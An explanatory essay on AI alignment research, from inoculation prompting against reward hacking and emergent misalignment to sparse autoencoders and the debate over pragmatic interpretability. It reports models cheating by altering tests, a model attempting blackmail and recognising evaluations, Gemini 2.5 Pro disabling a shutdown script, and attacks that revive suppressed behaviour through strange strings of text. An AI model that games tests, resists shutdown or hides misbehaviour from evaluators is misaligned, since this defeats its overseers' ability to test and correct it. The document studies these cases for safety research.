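Reward hacking can start the same process without anyone writing bad examples, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved in other settings. Dubiński and colleagues report that ordinary safety training with human feedback removed this misalignment from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

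Telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model cheated with this instruction in its prompts, and the researchers then tested it without the instruction. The timing of the instruction seems to matter. When the researchers instead added it to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on those, misalignment remained, especially in the agent tests.

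*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites work in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Inoculation carries an added risk in that setting, because a model with permission to cheat may try it more often and so discover more ways to do it.

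*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation prompting on two small Qwen models, using a number puzzle where they could cheat by changing the test. The training prompts ended with "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after that line was removed. This experiment measured whether the cheating itself persisted, not whether it spread to other kinds of misconduct.

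### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

Inoculation prompting can separate two habits that a model would otherwise learn together. In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When questioned later without that instruction, the new model answered in English, often still in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead produced a model that answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. The separation wasn't perfect, since inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well.

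Inoculation prompting also works when each example shows only one of the habits. In another dataset, half the examples were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples had the instruction, the model learned to answer in French.

In their own *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues ran four tests closer to real training problems:

- Models learned programming from solutions that passed only the visible test.
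- Models learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score.
- Models learned to find greatest common divisors from examples that always told the user they were right.
- Models learned to write persuasive replies from Reddit comments that were also abusive.

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all four tests and mostly preserved the useful skill. In the programming test, every solution in the training data was a cheat, yet models trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems correctly than before training.

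Small changes in wording could matter a lot. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." Developers also have to know which behavior they want to prevent. Early experiments suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

### Explaining away the bad behavior

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive the effect from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. They assume that the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each concept that the training data favor:

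ln π\*(y | x) = ln π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ ln cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and cᵢ a score for how clearly the answer expresses concept i. One of these concepts, u, may be unwanted, such as cheating on a test. An instruction P that asks for u makes answers with u more likely before any training takes place:

ln π₀(y | x, P) − ln π₀(y | x) ≈ λ ln c_u(x, y)

λ measures how much of the unwanted term the instruction supplies. Training only has to supply the rest, so the model learns less of that term than it would without the instruction.

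Suppose a model starts out using a hack with probability 0.01, and the training data favor it with probability 0.5. Training has to raise the log-probability by ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If an instruction has already raised the starting probability to 0.4, training has to add only ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2, which multiplies the probability by 1.25. If the same factor applied after the developer removed the instruction, the hack's probability would rise only from 0.01 to 0.0125. With the instruction in place, it would be 0.5, so the derivation predicts that the exact training instruction will bring the behavior back.

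The derivation also implies that instructions which elicit a behavior more strongly should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues had already proposed this as a rule for choosing instructions. Across their tests, the correlation between strength of elicitation and protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. However, their instructions protected against cheating at programming even though none of them made the untrained Qwen 2 base model cheat. This may not contradict the derivation, because an instruction could raise the probability of cheating a thousandfold and still leave it too low to show up in a few hundred answers.

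If inoculation works by supplying the bad behavior in advance, something other than a prompt should be able to supply it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce only the unwanted behavior. They attached it while a second adapter learned from mixed data, then discarded the first. This worked for a cipher that the model couldn't write on request and for hate speech that it refused to write, while prompts failed in both cases. The first adapter also lowered the loss at the start of the second stage, as one would expect if it left less for the second adapter to learn.

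In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with preventative steering, which adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removes it afterward. Bhalla and colleagues treat both as ways of explaining a concept away. Grant and colleagues confirmed that inoculation prompts lower the loss on examples with the trait, but found that steering can raise the loss at the strengths where it protects the model, so having less to learn can't be the whole reason that steering works.

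The two methods also differed on a model that already had the trait. When such a model received more "evil" training data, steering lowered its score for evil answers by 61 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the same training without protection. Inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7 points. This fits the derivation, in which an instruction reduces what the model learns but doesn't remove what it has already learned.

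### Does the instruction's meaning matter?

The derivation assumes that what the model learns under the instruction also applies without it. Riché and Warncke's work on arbitrary training prompts suggests that the model may instead tie its new behavior to the training context. In the example above, the probability without the instruction would then stay at 0.01, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 0.0125.

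An irrelevant instruction can distinguish between the two explanations. It doesn't make the hack more likely in advance, so the derivation predicts that it won't protect the model. If the model merely ties behavior to a context, any fixed instruction should protect it.

Tan and colleagues tested a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention the flaws in the code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Grant and colleagues trained models on "evil" answers under unrelated prompts. The models kept 97% of the evil behavior seen without any protection when the prompts were random sentences, and 95% when they were neutral instructions. Prompts asking for flattery had less consistent effects. The models kept 66% of the behavior on average, but scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0.

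Tan and colleagues also changed what an instruction meant to the model without changing its words. They first taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though it had not worked before this training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The Bob result is hard to explain if the words serve only as a label, but the Alice result shows that a learned association isn't always enough.

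The meaning of the instruction seems to account for most of the protection in these experiments, but some of it comes from the change of context, as Riché and Warncke argued. When Grant and colleagues tested their protected models under a system prompt different from the one used in training, most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared. Evil behavior also decreased for several of the irrelevant instructions.

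### Three accounts of the spread

Explaining away describes how to reduce an unwanted lesson, but not why a lesson about code would affect answers about medicine. Researchers have proposed three accounts of why this happens.

| Account | Why narrow training spreads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing persona | The model already represents a reckless or malicious character, and bad examples strengthen it | Blocking that representation during training should prevent the spread |
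| Easier broad solution | Becoming bad in general takes less change than becoming bad at one task | Models should stay narrow only if training discourages the broad change |
| Similarity | Training affects prompts more if the model represents them like the training data | Misalignment should fall with distance from the training data |

Nadaf tested the persona account on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf ran the unmodified model on the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The directions found this way overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics, including code and sports.

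Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. The persona account also implies that bad examples from several topics are better evidence of a bad character than the same number from one topic. Nadaf found that spreading the examples over four topics did cause more broad misalignment.

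These experiments show that something the model represented before fine-tuning can cause the spread. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the result doesn't show that one can block the spread while still letting the model learn that behavior. The educational control also didn't show the expected difference. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step.

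Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is easier to learn. Dubiński and colleagues cite the group's finding that broad and narrow misalignment have different directions in a model's activations, and that fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. This is compatible with the persona account, since a ready-made character might make the broad change easy, but it doesn't establish why the change is easy. Nadaf found that the loss curves about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones, which contradicts one possible explanation, that a model can move along the persona directions without its loss increasing much.

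Dubiński and colleagues tested training data that discouraged a fully general change in behavior. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and it also gave bad advice about making money in the maritime industry. The safe recipes had limited where the model misbehaved, but it had still learned something broader than putting poison in fish.

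Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the similarity account with 822 user prompts. They measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers to prompts farther from the training data scored lower for evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

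They also found that presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half on average. The standard test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code. If training had given the model a general evil persona, the form of the data would not obviously matter this much.

The clearest conflict is over whether all emergent misalignment uses the same direction. In one OLMo model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar directions (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one produced by insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. Nadaf found closely matching directions in separately trained models, but the published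 models he used had all been trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found matching directions for that kind of training.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a persona, because models told to act evil don't show the same decline with distance. The correlation for those models averaged −0.08, but this average combines −0.66 for the OLMo model with +0.69 for a Gemma model, so it is weak evidence of a general difference.

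Similarity to the training data only partly predicts where bad behavior will appear. Adding a few random words to a question changed how evil the answers were, and similarity didn't predict those changes. It also doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis, or why requesting the code for educational purposes should prevent it. The persona account better explains which behaviors spread. A combined account, in which training strengthens an existing character mainly in contexts similar to the training data, would fit most of these results, but it would need its own test.

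### How suppressed behavior comes back

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts. Even the original educational control showed some conditional misalignment. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models that had looked safe gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a classroom explanation like those in the training data. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

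A bigger problem was that harmless system prompts could make inoculated models misaligned. After training on insecure code under "You are a malicious, evil assistant," GPT-4.1 became misaligned when given prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompts didn't affect the original model or one trained on secure code.

In another test, a small set of examples taught models to identify as Hitler when a question asked for a particular format. Without inoculation, the models did so 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost zero in most runs. Restoring that instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

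Kwon and colleagues linked the return of suppressed behavior to a model's internal state, and similarity to that state during training also predicts which prompts will trigger the behavior better than similar wording does. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the amount of misalignment a prompt revived had a correlation of 0.89 with internal similarity and 0.67 with text similarity. When the revived behavior was writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity. A developer who searches only for prompts that read like the training instruction will therefore miss some triggers.

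These tests mostly used answers written in advance, often by people or other models. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model reasons first and then writes its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain Anthropic's better results. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. With the same instruction, 21.6% of its later answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Related harmless prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. In a similar test, training on the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

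Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's reasoning as well as its answers reduced the rate under the exact instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Much of this drop may not have come from the reasoning, since the rate fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only its empty markers. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation can be worthwhile because it lowers misalignment overall, but they warn developers not to rely on standard tests. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

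### Variants that close off the trigger

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that part of the problem comes from giving every example the same instruction, because the model then never sees what it should do when nobody asks for the bad behavior. Their stratified version repeats a set of clean examples, 5% of the data, until they make up 25% of training. These examples have varied ordinary prompts, including some that reject the bad behavior, and only the remaining examples have the inoculation instruction.

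Across six tests, this reduced unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the useful behavior. Mistakenly putting bad examples in the clean set weakened the protection considerably, but inoculating clean examples did little harm. A user could still ask for the bad behavior directly, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show it mainly when the instruction came with a password. A developer could then delete the password from users' requests.

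Riché and colleagues used adapters instead of a typed instruction. The adapters produced fewer and weaker surprise triggers than inoculation prompts, but the version that suppressed bad behavior most also kept less of the wanted behavior. When Africa and Holmes tried it on dangerous sports advice, it erased the historical background they wanted the model to keep.

Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first train only the token, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behavior, until the model can use it to recognize and name that behavior. They then fine-tune the model with the token as the inoculation instruction, and include clean examples as in the stratified method. Before release, the developer deletes the token from the model's vocabulary. In a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the old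 English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method.

The table shows how the same model did on other tasks when users typed the English instruction or a close variant. Harassment is scored out of 100.

| Unwanted behavior | Before fine-tuning | No inoculation | Stratified | Deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on reward hacks | 12.0% | 30.4% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
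| Programs written only to pass the test | 31.5% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Agreement with a wrong answer in mathematics | 51% | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |
| Harassment in replies | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

The token worked well on the first two tasks but was worse than the stratified method on flattery and harassment. It also reduced the useful behavior somewhat in an OLMo model. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the bad behavior without deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could search for a strange string of text that worked much like the missing token. Such strings recovered part of the bad behavior in Gemma and OLMo models, but not in Qwen.

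Francis Ward's team took a different route, described by Africa and Holmes as concurrent work.

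## Should research start from practical problems?

Developers began using inoculation prompting before researchers agreed on why it works. People who study science policy have long disagreed about whether research should start from practical problems like this, or start from theory and look for uses later. Donald Stokes argued that a single project can seek both understanding and use. AI researchers are now having a similar argument about interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. Sparse autoencoders are a useful test case because they came from theory. They did poorly on several practical tasks, but researchers learned more from those tests than from earlier work on improving the method's scores on its own metrics.

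### Understanding and use as separate aims

After the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded the US government to pay for basic research, which seeks knowledge without a practical goal. His report *Science, the Endless Frontier* encouraged a "linear model" in which basic research comes first, then applied research, then new products. *Innovation is not linear*, an article in Works in Progress, quotes an early National Science Foundation statement of this view, that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding". The article says that science is in an important sense the foundation for invention, but that the two interact much more than the model implies.

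Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it seeks a practical use, instead of placing it on a single line from basic to applied. The physicist Niels Bohr sought understanding, the inventor Thomas Edison sought use, and Louis Pasteur sought both. In the 1850s, distillers near Lille asked Pasteur to find out why their production of alcohol from beetroot varied. His studies of fermentation and similar problems laid the foundations of microbiology. Stokes said that "the mature Pasteur never did a study that wasn't applied" (quoted in Education Week, 2003).

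Pasteur's motives may have been less practical than this suggests. Before he met the distillers, he had studied asymmetric molecules and come to believe that only living things produce them. According to the Institut Pasteur, this idea led him to conclude that fermentation is a life process. The chemist Hervé This (2023) writes that Pasteur's work in Lille helped redirect his research, but that his hypothesis about molecules remained his main motive. The distillers may have given him a reason to pursue a theoretical question he already cared about.

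In *RIP*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Venkatesh Narayanamurti and colleagues object that Stokes still sorted research by the researcher's goal at the time. They traced six Nobel Prizes in physics over about fifty years and found that inventions and discoveries kept leading to one another. For example, Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented layered semiconductors that made better lasers. Other physicists used this work to study electrons confined to a thin layer, and discovered a new form of matter in which electrons act together like particles with a third of an electron's charge. That research also had practical uses, including transistors for cell phones.

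The KL penalty supports this criticism. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty to stop a music generator from forgetting what it had learned from songs. Nobody could have predicted direct preference optimization from that goal, because that method depended on what other people later did with the formula.

### Sparse autoencoders began with a theory

If networks store concepts in superposition, a single activation can be hard to interpret because the concepts' directions overlap. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, May 2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for further work on how networks compute. Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to do this. They adapted sparse coding, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces to research in the 1990s.

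A sparse autoencoder has a long list of features, usually far more than the activation has numbers. It gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, and a direction dᵢ. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, should rebuild the activation h. A typical training loss is

loss = ‖h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ × (number of features with fᵢ > 0)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

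The triangle of three concepts in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. The three arrows add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the total. The sets of strengths (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) therefore rebuild the same activation. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set and about 0.3 for the second, so training favors the first, which uses a single concept. This is the right choice if concepts rarely occur together, as the theory of superposition assumes.

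Google DeepMind's interpretability team once listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful, or whether the features matched concepts the model used.

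### What the practical tests found

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that didn't depend on those measures. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to count the words in a harmful sentence. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

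The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, with probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features. They expected the limited probes to do better on the unfamiliar examples. If each feature stood for a real concept, a probe that used only a few would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The score is the chance that the probe gives a harmful request a higher reading than a harmless one. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could fit it and classify similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

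The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on conversations, the drop on unfamiliar examples was still 0.039.

The autoencoder's features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing such flaws probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's value. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws.

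These results are hard to interpret as a test of superposition. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have a small set of features for it. Or the concepts may exist, and the autoencoder may have missed them. Smith and colleagues thought several such problems were probably involved. They deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

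Other practical results were also mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on general tests, even on safe inputs. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark until Jørgensen and Hansen chose the features more carefully.

More recent work raises doubts about whether the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This is a more serious failure than a poor score at detecting harmful requests, because the original aim was to find the true features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites research in which sparse autoencoders found apparently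 meaningful features in language models with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which a standard analysis seemed to detect responses to photographs of people. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized network as a control.

If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, there is also much less reason to build sparse autoencoders. They still seem useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they recognize a person or thing. Strengthening those features could make a model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

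### The pragmatic case

Experience with sparse autoencoders helped change how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chooses its research. The team's December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that reverse-engineering whole networks should be one approach among several, and that more interpretability researchers should work directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly propose judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

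The team recommends starting with a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Since nobody can study future models, researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should show whether they are making progress. They try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or adding a steering vector, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. Researchers can also begin by exploring whatever interests them, but the team suggests checking after about two weeks whether the results help with an objective task.

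The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one like "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

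This simple vector worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, despite the years of research on them. It also gave the auditors information that the ordinary tests had missed. But the 8% does not precisely measure how the model would behave with real users, because the vector may have only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it could in principle have contained concepts that directly encourage bad behavior. Google DeepMind doubts the latter but considers it important to check.

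The audit is better evidence for using simple methods than for choosing a task in advance. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic first wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use. They noticed that it then attempted blackmail more often in a test scenario, and the practical application came after that. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful for exploring.

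Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like an attempt to preserve itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind read the model's reasoning, without needing its activations, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, as their explanation predicted. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

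### When the task replaces the goal

A proxy task has the same weakness as a reward model, since the method with the highest score may exploit the test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people without stating its plan.

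The Claude audit could have gone wrong in this way too. Many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not increase blackmail. If the researchers had chosen the vector that produced the most blackmail, it might have caused blackmail directly rather than by removing the model's suspicion. Lindsey therefore warned against optimizing for the final result.

Google DeepMind recommends looking regularly for ways in which success at a task could fail to advance its goal, and replacing the task when that happens. This is sensible, but it is hard to know when to replace a task if the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Barez and colleagues list the reliability of proxies among the field's open problems.

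A method can also succeed at its task without teaching anyone how the model works. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that researchers will stop asking about understanding because scores on practical tasks are easier to compare. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and the resulting methods are compared with ones that ignore the internals, so researchers may drop a project that reveals something important but scores worse.

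Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 and which use a language model to translate another model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a translation, and that the translation may describe something the activation doesn't contain. A safety team might still find the translations useful, but that wouldn't show they are accurate. Earlier, ROME's edits also worked in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact, so their practical success left the theory behind them untested.

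Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test an explanation. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, and it did. A task like this is valuable because the explanation could have failed it. A task that measures only a tool's usefulness doesn't provide the same evidence.

One critic of Google DeepMind's proposal argued that it may discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team concedes that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. It expects such research to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The team also admits that it can't easily tell how many people really work on full reverse-engineering.

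### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led the measurements of reward model overoptimization, works on the kind of research Google DeepMind moved away from. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often finds that several assumptions were wrong.

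Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. Developers who know why an alignment technique works have a better chance of knowing which changes to a model would make it fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again. Defensive distillation supports his argument, since its inventors had good test results but had not understood what training did to the network's scores.

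Gao denies that ambitious research lacks clear measures of progress. Researchers can disable everything in a network except the parts they have identified, then test whether those parts are enough to produce a behavior. In 2022 a well-known explanation of one simple behavior required more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They trained new models designed to be easier to understand, so this doesn't show that anyone can explain an existing chatbot equally well. Every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

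A skeptic who commented on Gao's proposal doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. A supporter replied that practical methods have limits too. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a detector, it may learn to hide the signal while keeping the behavior. A deeper understanding of the model might let them correct the cause of the behavior instead.

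Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, but argues for pursuing it because success would be very valuable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends theory more broadly by comparing interpretability with genetics, which epidemiologists need even though it doesn't treat patients directly. The comparison is reasonable, but genetics had to make successful predictions before epidemiologists could rely on it. Sparse autoencoders were also based on a theory, and Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 improving them without learning whether they would be useful.

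### Choosing basic questions by their use

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies Stokes's framework to this dispute. It recommends that researchers choose practical problems but try to understand the phenomena behind them deeply. The hope is that this understanding will lead to solutions that work beyond the original problem, and help researchers predict where those solutions will stop working. Under this proposal, pragmatic researchers would keep investigating after a method succeeds, and ambitious researchers would choose questions that bear on a real problem.

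Other researchers have suggested choosing basic research questions according to what a safety case would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In the United States, for example, engineers must show that a new nuclear reactor design is expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. To do so, they analyze how individual failures could combine to cause an accident.

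Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100,000 years. If the same flood can disable both, they will fail together much more often, so calculating the risk requires knowing why each part fails.

Developers face the same problem if they want to argue that several safeguards make a chatbot safe. Coalson and Hong's work on refusal directions showed that a model with many ways to refuse may still have a single point of failure. A safety case would also need to put an upper limit on how often attacks nobody has tried would succeed, which tests with known attacks can't do. Both problems raise basic questions about how refusal works, and the practical need for a safety case makes those questions urgent.

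Nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for highly advanced AI, so for now, asking what one would require mainly helps researchers choose questions. Researchers who started this way would probably have studied how models refuse harmful requests, but they would have been less likely to work out the algebra of the KL penalty, which had no obvious connection to proving a chatbot safe.
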